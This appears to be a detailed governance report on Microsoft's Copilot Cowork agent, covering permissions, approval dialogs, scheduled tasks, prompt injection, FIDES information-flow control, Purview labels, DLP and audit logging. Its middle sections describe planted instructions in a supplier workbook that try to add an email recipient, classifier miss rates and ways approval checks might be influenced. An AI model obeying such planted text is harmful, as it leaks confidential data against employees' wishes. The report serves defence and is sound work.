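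An access review starts with finding out who can open what. Microsoft offers a report on individual items that are open to "Everyone", and planned to release another by June 2026 that lists every site a given user or group can access. The second report comes closest to what Spataro described. An administrator could look up the finance employee and see which sites Cowork could reach on that person's behalf, but not which files and emails.

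Somebody then has to decide which of those permissions are mistakes, and often only the site's owner can tell. Collab365's *Microsoft ties SharePoint cleanup tools to Copilot and agent readiness* mentions attestation policies, which prompt site owners to confirm at intervals that a site's details and access are still right. However, in CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations deferred or limited access reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them.

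For a sensitive site, an administrator can skip much of this by using restricted access control. According to Microsoft, this limits the site to members of a chosen group, even if other people already had permission or a sharing link. It should apply to Cowork without extra setup, because Cowork uses the employee's permissions and SharePoint will refuse any employee outside the group.

Restricted Content Discovery is quicker but weaker. It hides a site from Copilot and organisation-wide search without changing the site's permissions. Until this summer, files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared could still appear. In July, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it would close this gap by the end of the month.

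The July notice covers Copilot's search and chat features but doesn't mention Cowork, which Microsoft says can browse SharePoint folders as well as search. A person with permission can still visit a hidden site and open its files. Cowork signs in as that person, so it may be able to do the same if it has a link or the site's location. A company should test this with a harmless file before relying on hiding a site to keep Cowork away from anything important.

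It is still a sensible stopgap. EPC Group recommends hiding the riskiest sites first, then correcting their permissions, then setting safer defaults for new content. For example, Microsoft suggests making sharing links work by default only for specific people instead of the whole organisation.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) advises companies to start with a pilot, using a small number of licences assigned through a group, because only real user activity can show whether the other measures work. A pilot limits how many people's permissions Cowork can use, but it doesn't reduce what any of them can reach, so a pilot with five directors could expose more data than one with 200 junior employees. A good pilot would therefore include ordinary staff from several departments and have them ask Cowork for things they shouldn't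 be able to find, such as salaries.

### Who can switch Cowork on

Employees can now use Cowork only if they have a Copilot licence and their company has turned on usage-based billing. According to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*, only Global and Billing administrators can turn it on. AI and License administrators can then create spending policies that set which groups can use Cowork and how much they can spend.

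Administrators therefore make a decision about access to company data on a page about costs, where they enter a subscription, a monthly spending limit and the people who should receive alerts. The setup covers every user in the organisation by default, so pressing Activate without changing it gives Cowork to everyone with a Copilot licence at once. To start with a pilot group, the administrator has to choose "Customize setup configuration" first.

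A separate setting controls whether employees can see Cowork. If it is visible but billing is off, employees can request access from inside the app, and Microsoft tells administrators to weigh policy, cost and compliance. For each request, Microsoft lists the app, the person's licence and their current spending policy, so an administrator has to look elsewhere to find out what that person can open. Administrators can also use a security group to exclude particular people from Copilot.

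Microsoft was less cautious during the preview. On 30 March, it notified administrators that Cowork was "enabled by default" for eligible tenants and that they didn't need to do anything. A company was eligible if it had joined Frontier, allowed Microsoft's own agents and left Anthropic enabled as a subprocessor (Anthropic was enabled by default outside the EU). Employees could then install Cowork themselves. A company that had joined Frontier to try something else could therefore have had Cowork enabled as well.

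The March notice described Cowork as off by default for EU tenants. In an April revision, Microsoft (2026) explained that the setting off by default was the one for Anthropic as a subprocessor. With that setting off, employees might still see Cowork but be unable to use it.

At general availability on 16 June, Microsoft reversed the general rule and made Cowork "off by default." This was an improvement because it gave companies a chance to review permissions first. According to itelio's *Cowork in Frontier*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, existing preview users kept their access until 30 June without any billing setup, which was required from 1 July.

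The default may since have changed again for smaller companies. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported that from 2 November Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for "eligible services" under Copilot Business, its licence for small and midsize businesses. Millward doesn't say whether Cowork is one of them. It probably is, because Microsoft's billing guidance listed only two services that used this kind of billing, Cowork and the programming interface for Work IQ. A small company with a Copilot Business licence should check its cost management page, even if nobody there has turned Cowork on.

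## Approval before actions and defences against planted instructions

SharePoint's permission check keeps Cowork out of files the employee can't open, but it doesn't determine whether Cowork should email figures to an auditor. The employee decides that in an approval dialog. In its application card for Cowork, Microsoft calls the approval system the product's "primary safety mechanism".

### The dialog before the email goes out

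By this point in the finance task, Cowork has merged the four workbooks, written the summary and drafted the email. It pauses before sending the email and shows a preview. In its user guide, Microsoft tells employees to check the recipients, the content and any other details. A "Show parameters" option displays the technical details of the action.

For medium- and high-risk actions, the dialog also shows a risk level. Microsoft doesn't explain in the guide how it sets these levels. An email with Confidential figures to another company should get a higher rating than a lunch invitation to a colleague, but a company would have to test both to confirm this.

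The employee can then choose from these options:

- **Send** lets this one email go.
- **Don't ask again**, in a dropdown next to Send, lets it go and skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation.
- **Cancel** stops the email, and Cowork moves on with the rest of the request.
- **Approve All** appears when several approvals are pending and lets all of them proceed at once.

Approve All is the riskiest of these for a busy person. If Cowork has prepared one email for the colleagues and another for the auditor, a single click sends both.

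The preview works best for mistakes a person can see at a glance, such as a wrong name in the address line. It is much less useful for checking the attachment. The employee can open the merged workbook beside the chat, but nobody will check 50,000 rows by scrolling, and a column from the Confidential workbook looks like any other.

A wrong recipient can also get into the draft if Cowork isn't sure which of two auditors the employee means. Cowork can ask, but if the employee presses Skip, it continues with the information it has. The approval dialog may then be the last chance to notice a bad guess.

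The employee can also pause Cowork before any dialog appears. A soft pause lets it finish its current step, while a hard pause stops it mid-step. Microsoft recommends a soft pause for checking intermediate results, but a hard pause is better if Cowork is doing something alarming, because the current step may be the problem. Neither can undo an email that has already been sent. Microsoft also notes that some background operations, such as running scripts, don't appear as individual steps, which limits what the employee can catch by watching.

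### Which actions need approval

Microsoft has published several lists of actions that need approval, and they don't quite match. Together, the Microsoft notice from March, the application card, the user guide and the Microsoft getting-started guide cover:

- sending emails and posting Teams messages
- scheduling, declining or rescheduling meetings
- writing, editing or moving files
- setting up Outlook mail rules, for which Cowork shows exactly what the rule will do
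- making payments and submitting personal information to outside websites
- changing account settings, cancelling subscriptions and deleting files
- making health-related submissions, government filings and security changes.

The last three groups come from the getting-started guide, which covers both personal and business accounts. Changes to records in outside services also need approval by default.

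Searching and reading aren't on any of the lists. This is a reasonable choice, because a dialog for every file would make Cowork unusable, but Cowork may have read hundreds of emails and documents before the employee sees the first approval prompt.

The application card describes Cowork's approvals more accurately than Microsoft's September overview does. The card says Cowork needs approval only for sensitive actions, while the overview says it needs approval for every action. The overview's claim follows a short list of tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, and is nearly right for those tasks but wrong for Cowork's actions as a whole. An employee who believes it might assume that Cowork has done nothing until a dialog appears.

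According to the overview, Cowork can delete emails while tidying an inbox. The getting-started guide's list includes deleting files, but none of the lists mentions deleting emails. An administrator could use a test mailbox to check in five minutes whether Cowork asks for approval before deleting them.

Microsoft also says in the card that approval ensures "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". This is true only if choosing "Don't ask again" counts as consent to emails the employee hasn't seen.

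### How long an approval lasts

Microsoft limits "Don't ask again" to one conversation to reduce the damage from a permission that the user didn't mean to give. This makes sense because people click it with a particular task in mind. An employee who lets Cowork send 30 meeting reminders without asking has decided that those reminders are harmless. If next week's conversation is about redundancies, the employee shouldn't have to remember that they clicked it while organising a meeting.

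It's less clear what counts as a similar action. Suppose Cowork emails the colleagues first, and the employee chooses "Don't ask again". In the card, Microsoft says the choice applies to a "type of action", which suggests that it covers all emails in that conversation. If so, the email to the auditor would go out without a preview. It's safest to use the option only when every remaining message in the conversation is equally routine.

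The side panel's Permissions section lists the actions an employee has approved in this way. It's worth checking before returning to an old task, because employees can reopen and continue a conversation from My tasks, and Microsoft gives no time limit after which a conversation ends automatically.

Approvals for connectors can last beyond one conversation, according to Heil's review of Microsoft's current documentation in *Copilot Cowork Governance* (2026). For each tool that can change data in an outside service, the user can choose "Always allow", which carries over to later conversations. The setting resets to "Needs approval" if the publisher changes the tool. Heil, who holds Microsoft's MVP award, found no documented setting that lets an administrator force approval or disable "Always allow".

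A company can decide who gets Cowork, but it apparently can't control how carefully they use it. If the company wants somebody to approve every change to its customer database, it has to train its employees or restrict their rights in the database itself.

### Scheduled and event-driven tasks

All of this depends on somebody being there to press Send, and often nobody is. Users can have up to 25 scheduled prompts, according to Heil, as well as tasks that start when an email or Teams message arrives.

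Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork* explains that when an event-driven task needs to send a message or change a record in another system, Cowork prepares the action and holds it for approval. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), on Microsoft's release blog for Cowork, calls this default "draft-and-approve" but adds that users decide "how much autonomy each trigger gets".

Users can give their approval in advance. According to the getting-started guide, Cowork may collect the approvals for a scheduled task during setup "so the task can run unattended in the future". Heil describes the same arrangement for automated tasks in general, and notes that a saved sign-in combined with "Always allow" has the same effect for a connector.

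Suppose the finance employee schedules the merge and the email to the auditor for six o'clock every Friday evening. Without advance approval, Cowork should do the merge, draft the email and wait. The task list has a status for this, "Needs user input". The auditor then probably gets the figures on Monday. If the employee approves the email in advance, it goes out on Friday, but they have approved it before its contents exist. If somebody adds a sheet of salaries to one of the workbooks in November, an approval from September may still cover sending it to the auditor.

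When an employee activates a scheduled prompt, Cowork offers to run it immediately so that they can watch and approve its actions. This is a good way to catch a badly worded request, but it does little to protect against planted instructions in a file that arrives after that first run.

Keema (2026), in *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork*, tested the feature in July with a daily summary of World Cup results. The confirmation card offered to run each summary in a new conversation, which was the default, or in the same one. If "Don't ask again" lasts as long as the conversation, a schedule that reuses the same conversation might keep an old permission in effect for months. Neither Keema nor Microsoft addresses this possibility, which the default avoids.

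Keema also set the task for 08:00 and saw the next run listed as 17:00 Japanese time. The nine-hour gap suggests Cowork read the time as UTC. An employee who plans to be at their desk to approve a scheduled task should check when it will run.

Event-driven tasks raise a harder problem because outsiders can start them. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer emails about renewing a contract. Cowork summarises the thread, retrieves the deal terms and account history, uses Excel to model options such as a discount, and drafts a reply. The customer's email starts the task and supplies part of what the model reads, and the company's internal pricing analysis is in the same conversation as the reply to that customer.

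A person reads the reply before it is sent if the trigger is still on draft-and-approve, but perhaps nobody does if the user has given it more autonomy. Companies should tell employees to keep the default for any trigger an outsider can set off, although Heil's findings suggest companies can't enforce this.

### How carefully people review an agent's requests

How well an approval dialog protects users depends on how carefully they read it. Microsoft gives no figures in its Cowork documentation for how often users cancel an action or how long they spend on the preview. The best-known public numbers come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers, so they are at best a rough guide to what office workers do in Cowork.

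Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which it published a month earlier, found in data from real sessions that newer users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

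The 93% approval rate doesn't show how careful people are, because if nearly all of the agent's requests were fine, approving nearly all of them was correct. To measure how careful people are, a researcher would have to mix some harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many are approved.

The rate does show how rarely the prompt changes anything, which is itself a problem. If an employee sees 20 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, they would see a harmful one about every 100 working days. After five months of pressing Send with no ill effects, most people would not be reading the prompts closely.

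The figures on experience suggest that people stop checking each step and watch for signs of trouble instead. That may work quite well for programmers, who can run tests and usually go back to an earlier version of the code. It suits Cowork less well, because users can't test an email to an auditor or undo it once the auditor has read it.

### Why a model may follow instructions in a workbook

Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in content that an agent reads, makes careful review more important because somebody may be trying to get a harmful request past the employee. If the finance employee found a note in a supplier's workbook asking any AI assistant to send the results to an extra address, they would wonder who wrote it. A language model is more easily fooled because it receives Microsoft's system instructions, the employee's request and the workbook's text as one long sequence,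 and its training has made it good at following instructions that appear in text.

Programmers once had a similar problem with databases, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. They largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can mark where a workbook begins and ends and train a model not to follow instructions between the marks, but the model will still sometimes follow them.

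The model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because an employee might attach a checklist and ask Cowork to work through it. The sentence "send the summary to the following people" would be a legitimate part of that task, but the same sentence in a supplier's workbook might be an attack. Telling the two apart depends on who wrote the sentence and what the employee wanted, and the model may not be able to determine either from the text alone.

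At the top of the getting-started guide, Microsoft warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". Microsoft advises users to pause a task if Cowork asks for unfamiliar approvals or attempts something they didn't intend, and tells them that they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf. That's a lot to ask of the finance employee, who can't see a hidden instruction and may not know what a normal approval looks like.

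### The defences Microsoft documents

Microsoft describes its defences against prompt injection most fully in a security article that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and doesn't mention Cowork. The article lists classifiers that detect and block planted instructions, human approval for actions that could alter content or send it out, and the removal of unnecessary routes for data to leave. If these defences fail, the user's own permissions still limit what Copilot can do.

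A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a piece of text contains an attack. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the text. Classifiers are fast, cheap to run and need no human attention, but they miss some attacks. If one caught 99% of attempts, an attacker who sent 1,000 different emails would still get about ten past it. A stricter classifier could block more legitimate work, because ordinary business documents are full of instructions such as "please forward this to Maria".

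It isn't certain how much of the article applies to Cowork, though approval and permission limits clearly do. Only some of the routes by which data could leave can be removed, because people buy the product to send emails and post messages. The application card mentions AI-based filters for hate speech, violence, sexual content, self-harm and protected material, but not for prompt injection. Cowork probably uses Copilot's injection classifiers, since it would be strange to leave them out of the product that needs them most, but a customer can't confirm this from the card.

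The card also lists metaprompting, which means giving the model standing system instructions. Microsoft says these guide Cowork towards the company's AI principles and tell it to decline inappropriate requests. System instructions could also tell a model to treat text in documents as information, not orders. That would help, but the model reads such an instruction as text too, so a cleverly written document can still weaken its effect.

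Much of the protection therefore depends on approval. Approval should work well against a planted instruction that adds a recipient, because the new address appears in the preview. It works less well when the instruction changes the content, because a wrong bank account number in a summary looks as plausible as the right one.

Approval also depends on how Cowork decides to open the dialog, which Microsoft hasn't explained. If fixed code in the harness checks every tool call, a planted instruction can't switch the check off, but if the model judges which actions are sensitive, an attacker could try to influence that judgment. Fixed code is the obvious design, and Microsoft may well have used it.

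### The safety tests in the application card

Microsoft tested Cowork for "indirect jailbreak", meaning attacks through content, and for "unauthorized action execution". According to the card, testers in the second test tried to manipulate Cowork into emailing unintended recipients, acting without proper approval or bypassing permission boundaries. The testers used hostile text prompts and scored the responses with automated classifiers and AI models as judges, with manual testing "where needed".

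The card omits the scores, the number of attacks and the date of the tests. It describes a good result as Cowork consistently declining unsafe requests, but doesn't report how often that happened. A reader can conclude that Microsoft looked for these problems, but not that it found few of them.

Even a published score wouldn't show by itself whether the model resisted an attack or a filter caught it, because Microsoft ran the tests with its safety components switched on. That is a fair way to assess the product as customers use it. The card also names only Claude models, and Microsoft has since added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family to Cowork. Models differ in how easily planted text misleads them, so results for one are a poor guide to another.

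Microsoft says in its security article that it hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine Copilot implementations and resolved what the firm found. It doesn't say that Cowork was one of the nine. Customers can download a third-party vulnerability assessment from Microsoft's Service Trust Portal.

### Information-flow control and FIDES

Classifiers and system instructions make a successful attack less likely. Microsoft's researchers have also worked on a system that blocks certain actions even if planted instructions have influenced the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes this system, called FIDES.

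Information-flow control, an old idea in computer security, attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as the data moves, and applies fixed rules based on the labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, describes the two most important kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label marks it as public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high).

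The paper orders the labels from trusted to untrusted (T ⊑ U) and from public to secret (L ⊑ H). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the higher label of each kind, so anything mixed with untrusted data is untrusted, and anything mixed with secret data is secret.

Suppose the employee made two of the four workbooks and neither contains anything sensitive, so both are labelled (T, L). The Confidential workbook is (T, H). The fourth came from a supplier, so it is (U, L). The merged workbook is (U, H) because one source was untrusted and another was confidential. The summary draws on the merged workbook, so it takes the same label. No AI model's judgement is involved in assigning these labels, so no text in the supplier's workbook can change the result.

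Labels that mark data only as secret or public are too crude for an office, where most information must be kept from someone. A more useful confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the finance team and the auditor may both read three of the workbooks, but only the finance team may read the Confidential one, then only the finance team may read the merged version. A rule for the email tool could require every recipient to be on the list, so the system would block an email sending the merged version to the auditor.

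Blocking the email might be wrong, because auditors often have good reasons to see confidential figures. A company could add the auditor to the workbook's readers, or have the rule open an approval dialog instead of blocking the email. The dialog could tell the employee that the attachment contains figures from a file the auditor isn't cleared to read. An employee is far more likely to stop and think about that than about a routine preview with a Send button.

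Integrity labels are harder to use because the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, has one running context. Once the planner reads a single cell from the supplier's workbook, its whole context becomes untrusted. A sensible rule would let the agent send email only if trusted data alone led to the decision, but that rule would then block every later email in the task, including the one the employee asked for.

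FIDES deals with this by hiding untrusted data from the planner. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, in which the planner works with a placeholder for the supplier's workbook and doesn't see the contents. If a task requires reading them, a second model does so, and that model can't call any tools. In the finance task, the planner can decide from the employee's request alone to merge the four files and email the result. The list of recipients also comes from the request, so it stays trusted. A planted instruction might still spoil the wording of the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

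Some tasks don't fit this pattern. If the employee asks Cowork to follow whatever instructions are in the supplier's email, the plan has to depend on untrusted text, as it does in many event-driven tasks. The system then has to block the action or ask a person.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring how agents handle prompt injection. They report that it completed a wide range of tasks securely, with a "modest loss in utility" compared with agents without such protection. Their formal guarantee covers explicit flows, where the agent copies or passes on data. It doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour, such as whether it replied.

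The method also depends on accurate labels. If nobody has marked the salary file as secret, a fixed rule will let it through every time. A company with messy permissions would probably start with messy labels too.

Microsoft doesn't mention FIDES or information-flow control among Cowork's safety components, so there's no public evidence that Cowork uses either. According to its FAQ, Cowork does display the highest sensitivity label among the files and emails in a conversation, which is how FIDES would combine secrecy labels. But displaying the label doesn't block an email, so the employee in the finance case might see the word Confidential on the screen and still press Send.

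## Labels, data loss prevention and audit records in Microsoft Purview

On its own, the Confidential label on an employee's screen is only a reminder. To prevent leaks, a company can use Purview to make the label encrypt files, or write data loss prevention (DLP) rules that stop Cowork from using labeled files. Purview's audit log, legal search and monitoring rules are useful only after a leak, when they can help the company find out, perhaps weeks later, that Cowork sent figures to the wrong person.

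Microsoft documents these controls for Cowork separately from the rest of Copilot. On its Purview page for Cowork, Microsoft writes that long tasks across several apps can lead to "different behaviors and feature support". A control that works in Copilot Chat may therefore not work in Cowork. Microsoft describes many of the details only for Copilot.

### Opening an encrypted workbook

In the finance case, the Confidential label has so far been only a tag, but a company can also set it to encrypt the workbook. The workbook is then unreadable without a key. Microsoft's Azure Rights Management service issues the key along with each person's usage rights. The VIEW right lets a person open and read the file, and EXTRACT lets them copy its contents elsewhere.

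According to the Purview page, an AI app can return encrypted data only if the user has both rights. An employee with only VIEW can read the workbook on screen but can't have an AI model work on it. The restriction makes sense because merging one workbook into another is a kind of copying. It is also an exception to the rule that Cowork can open whatever the employee can open.

A company can use this exception to keep certain files away from AI models. Bertram (2026) points out in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a label that encrypts a file without granting EXTRACT blocks summaries everywhere, including where DLP rules don't apply. But people also can't copy from the file. That might be fine for board minutes, but it would frustrate a finance team that constantly moves figures between workbooks.

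Microsoft contradicts itself on whether Cowork can read encrypted files. It says in the application card that Cowork "can't read encrypted or rights-protected files" and makes no exception for users with both rights. The card and the document it contradicts were both current in mid-June.

The card is probably better evidence of what Cowork did at the time, because Microsoft wrote it for Cowork alone. The Purview page's statement about VIEW and EXTRACT is in a passage about "AI apps" in general, and the Cowork-specific points below it cover only how Cowork displays and inherits labels.

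The card's wording may also simplify a set of narrower limits. In its data protection article for Copilot, Microsoft says that Copilot agents can't read files with user-defined permissions, where the person who applies the label chooses who gets which rights. Microsoft also says that Copilot in Word and PowerPoint can't generate content from encrypted files, while Copilot Chat can use some of them. If Cowork has similar limits, the card's wording would be roughly right but not true of every encrypted file.

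Until Microsoft clarifies this, a company shouldn't rely on the card to keep Cowork out of encrypted files, or build a process that needs Cowork to read them. The company can test this with one encrypted workbook and two accounts, one with both rights and one with only VIEW.

Other kinds of protection are clearer, at least for Copilot:

- **Double Key Encryption** keeps Copilot out, according to Microsoft. One of the two keys stays with the customer, so Microsoft can't open the file alone.
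- **S/MIME**, an older standard for encrypting email, also keeps Copilot from returning the message.
- **A password on a document** keeps AI apps out unless the user already has the document open in the same app. That exception shouldn't help Cowork, which works in the cloud.
- **Customer Key** doesn't keep Copilot out, even though the company supplies the encryption key.

Another label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending content to Microsoft for analysis. Bertram notes that the content is still available to Copilot Chat, so a company shouldn't expect the setting to keep it from Cowork.

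### The label on the new files

Suppose the label is again only a tag, and Cowork can read all four workbooks. Companies give each label a priority number, for example 0 for Public, 1 for General, 2 for Confidential and 3 for Highly Confidential. In the finance case, two workbooks are General, the supplier's workbook has no label, and the fourth is Confidential.

When Cowork creates a file from several sources, the file takes the highest-priority label among them. The summary therefore becomes Confidential, even if it mentions the Confidential workbook only once. It also gets the label's protection settings, including a "Confidential" footer if the label adds one.

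Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, calls this classification by provenance, because the label does not depend on the new text's content. The label can be too strict, as when one Confidential source makes a harmless paragraph Confidential. It can also be too lax, since a file that combines three General workbooks would still be General, even though together they might reveal which office a company plans to close. The supplier's unlabelled workbook would not affect the label even if it held the most sensitive figures.

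The Purview page lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not Excel or PDF, as places where new content inherits a label. The Word summary and the email should therefore become Confidential, but it's less certain that the merged workbook will. This gap is significant because the merged workbook could contain every row of the Confidential workbook.

The gap may be in the documentation rather than the product. In its June release post, Microsoft said that labels are "inherited and displayed end-to-end". According to a 1 July release note that Kusenberg found, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot now take the highest label in the data used, and Copilot notifies the user if it can't apply one. As Kusenberg describes it, the note isn't limited to certain file types. But it is about Copilot, and Kusenberg warns against assuming that every agent and file type behaves the same way. An administrator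 can check by opening a merged workbook in Excel and looking at its label.

In his own test, Kusenberg used invented data about a company acquisition and asked Copilot to turn a Highly Confidential conversation into a Word report. Copilot replied that the report had kept its classification. Kusenberg didn't count this as evidence, because a model had written it, so he opened the report in Word and found the label. This suggests that Word documents made by Copilot keep their labels, but he checked only one report and didn't test Cowork.

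Data loss prevention rules and other Purview controls depend on the label saved in the file, so the label that Cowork displays in the conversation doesn't prove that those controls apply.

If someone encrypted a workbook without using a label, new files created from it don't inherit the encryption, so a summary of the workbook could be open to anyone who receives it. Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams chats and meetings. If Cowork has the same limitation, a report based on a confidential Teams channel would start with no label, although one based on a labelled calendar event might inherit the event's label.

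The employee can also change an inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't require labels. This option is necessary because the automatic choice will sometimes be wrong, but the person who can lower the label is often in a hurry to send the file. For example, if the Confidential label encrypts files so that only staff can open them, the auditor won't be able to open the summary. The employee's easiest fix is to change the label to General and send it again.

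### What a DLP rule checks

A DLP rule has a condition, such as a file having the label Confidential, and an action, such as blocking Copilot from processing that file. The administrator also chooses where the rule applies, which Purview calls a location. Cowork and Copilot share a location, so one policy covers both.

The condition can be either a label or a sensitive information type, which is a type of data that Purview can recognise in text, such as a credit card or passport number. Companies can also define their own types, such as customer numbers in their own format. In its guide to DLP for Copilot, Microsoft says a single rule can't use both conditions, though a policy can contain a rule for each.

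| What the rule looks for | What it blocks | Effect on the finance task |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen label on a file or email | Use of the item's contents | Cowork can't use the Confidential workbook |
| Sensitive data in the typed prompt | Any response to the prompt | None, unless the employee types such data |
| Sensitive data in the typed prompt | Web search for that prompt | None, for the same reason |

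Only the label rule would make much difference in this case. The prompt rules check only what the employee types, and the sensitive data is in the workbooks, not in the request to merge four files and email the result.

With a DLP rule for the Confidential label, the employee would still have permission to open the workbook in SharePoint, but Cowork could not use its contents. Microsoft says the file may still appear among the sources for a response. A title such as "Redundancies, Leeds office" can therefore leak sensitive information.

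In Copilot Chat, the user sees a message that organisational policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that companies can now change the link in this message to lead to their own guidance. This small change is useful because people who understand why a file is off limits are less likely to look for a way around the rule.

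It is unclear what Cowork does if a rule blocks one file halfway through a task. If it is merging four workbooks and continues with the other three, the revenue total will be wrong but look normal. An employee watching the task might notice a message about the blocked file. If the merge runs every Friday evening, nobody may notice until an auditor asks why revenue has fallen.

None of these rules checks what Cowork writes or whom it emails. To check those, the company needs a separate DLP policy for Exchange, Microsoft's email system, because choosing the Copilot location switches off all other locations in the same policy. Cowork sends email as the employee, so an Exchange rule that blocks Confidential attachments to outsiders should also stop Cowork's email to the auditor. But the rule depends on the label, so if the merged workbook didn't inherit one, the employee could later send only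 that workbook to the auditor and the rule wouldn't block it.

### Where the rules don't reach

Employees can get around a label rule by accident. DLP doesn't scan files that a user uploads directly into a prompt, so an employee who can't get Cowork to use the SharePoint copy of the Confidential workbook might download it and drag it into the chat. Two of the four workbooks in the task were uploaded directly anyway. Uploaded files may end up in OneDrive, where a label rule might catch them later, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it does.

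Microsoft's April guide to DLP for Copilot lists other limits. Rules on labelled emails cover only those sent since 1 January 2025, and no rule covers calendar invites. A policy change can take up to four hours to take effect, so a new rule can't be relied on to stop a task that is already going wrong, and the employee would have to press Cancel.

According to Bertram, blocking labelled files requires Microsoft's more expensive E5 licences or an add-on. A company with Copilot and E3 licences but without the add-on can label all its files, but it can't make Copilot's DLP act on the labels.

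Microsoft's *Learn about the default data loss prevention policy* explains that the default Copilot policy starts in simulation mode, in which Purview only logs what it detects and doesn't block anything. Simulation is useful for finding out how much work a rule would interrupt. But an administrator who sees the policy in the list and doesn't check its mode could easily think it is blocking sensitive prompts.

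Even a correctly configured rule can fail. Windows Report's *New DLP Update Stops Copilot From Reading Sensitive Office Files* mentions a bug that let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise confidential emails. A good way to check for such failures is to keep a harmless file labelled Confidential and ask Cowork about it every month or so.

### When DLP came to Cowork

Microsoft's statements about DLP for Cowork changed several times in 2026:

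- **May:** In a training page, Microsoft said that labels and DLP policies "apply to all Cowork interactions".
- **16 June:** At general availability, Microsoft still listed DLP as "coming soon".
- **8 September:** In a roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) planned a preview of DLP for Cowork that month and general availability in October.
- **9 November:** Albert Hoitingh, who writes the blog Information security and compliance, reported in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) that all three kinds of rule now covered Cowork.
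- **3 December:** Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on a further control, planned for January 2027.

The May statement was wrong, or at best badly misleading. "All Cowork interactions" naturally includes what Cowork reads, and Microsoft didn't plan even a preview of DLP protection for that until September. A company that believed the training page could have spent the summer thinking its rules kept Cowork out of Confidential files. Microsoft may have meant ordinary DLP rules, such as those in Exchange, which should apply to an email that Cowork sends as the employee.

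Cowork now inherits the DLP rules that companies already had for Copilot. Hoitingh advises checking how this affects people's work before expanding the use of Cowork. A rule that causes little trouble in chat could break a long task that worked well in September. Because the two products share a DLP policy location, a company apparently can't set looser rules for Cowork alone to avoid this, or stricter ones if it worries more about an agent that can send email.

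The biggest weakness of the current rules is that they protect only labelled files. The January control would address this by excluding sensitive files and emails from Cowork's answers even if nobody has labelled them. Windows Forum describes these items as "pre-classified", presumably meaning that Purview has already scanned them and found something sensitive. If so, a salary file that Purview hasn't scanned yet would remain available to Cowork.

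Labelling everything first is slow, even though Purview can apply labels automatically. According to Hoitingh, the new limit is 500,000 SharePoint and OneDrive files a day for each tenant. At that rate, a company with 10 million files would need at least 20 days, and it would first have to write rules to distinguish sensitive files, such as salary lists, from the rest.

In *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, Hoitingh adds that Microsoft has announced attachment scanning, which should help with the upload problem. Until that feature enters preview, uploaded and linked files remain unscanned. Most of the features Microsoft announced at Ignite are due to enter preview in January. Microsoft expects the control that Windows Forum describes to reach both preview and general availability that month, which leaves little time to fix any problems found during the preview.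 Hoitingh advises treating roadmap dates in general as "planning signals, not commitments".

A different control could do more against prompt injection. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from using emails from outside or untrusted domains in its answers, so the model never reads instructions planted in them. The setting went into preview in June 2026, but general availability isn't due until June 2027, and Microsoft's notice mentions only Copilot and Copilot Chat, not Cowork. In Cowork, it would presumably also prevent useful tasks such as drafting a reply to a customer.

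### What the audit log records

If the figures reach the wrong person anyway, an investigator would probably start with the audit log. It records how and when people use Cowork, and can include references to the Microsoft 365 files Cowork opened and their labels. Microsoft's list of typical events includes new conversations, browser tasks, file uploads and runs of scheduled prompts. It also includes changes to a user's skills and plugins, including sharing them, and files that Cowork saves to the user's OneDrive.

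For the finance task, the log should show the new conversation, the two uploads, the two SharePoint workbooks and the new files. This is much better than what Anthropic offered companies for Claude Cowork in March.

Microsoft's list of typical events doesn't include approvals. There may be other events, but Microsoft doesn't say that Purview records when someone presses Send or chooses "Don't ask again". The omission is odd because approval is the product's main safety mechanism. If the employee later denies approving the email to the auditor, the log may not show whether they did.

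Cowork acts with the employee's identity, so the company can trace an email to the right account but may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent wrote it. To find out, an investigator would have to match the time of the email with the Cowork conversation. Lamanna's launch claim that actions and outputs are "auditable" is therefore fairly accurate for files but less so for decisions.

### What legal search can find

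The full text of prompts and responses is in the user's mailbox. A company's lawyers can search it with eDiscovery, Purview's tool for finding, preserving and exporting material for legal cases. They choose the user's mailbox as the source and filter for "Copilot activity". The filter returns everything the user has done with any Copilot or other AI app, so the lawyers may have to pick Cowork's conversations out of months of unrelated ones.

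Microsoft's list of what eDiscovery covers for Cowork includes:

- the full text of conversations
- files that Cowork created and saved to OneDrive
- scheduled prompts and the conversations they produced
- files that the user uploaded, if OneDrive or the conversation still has them.

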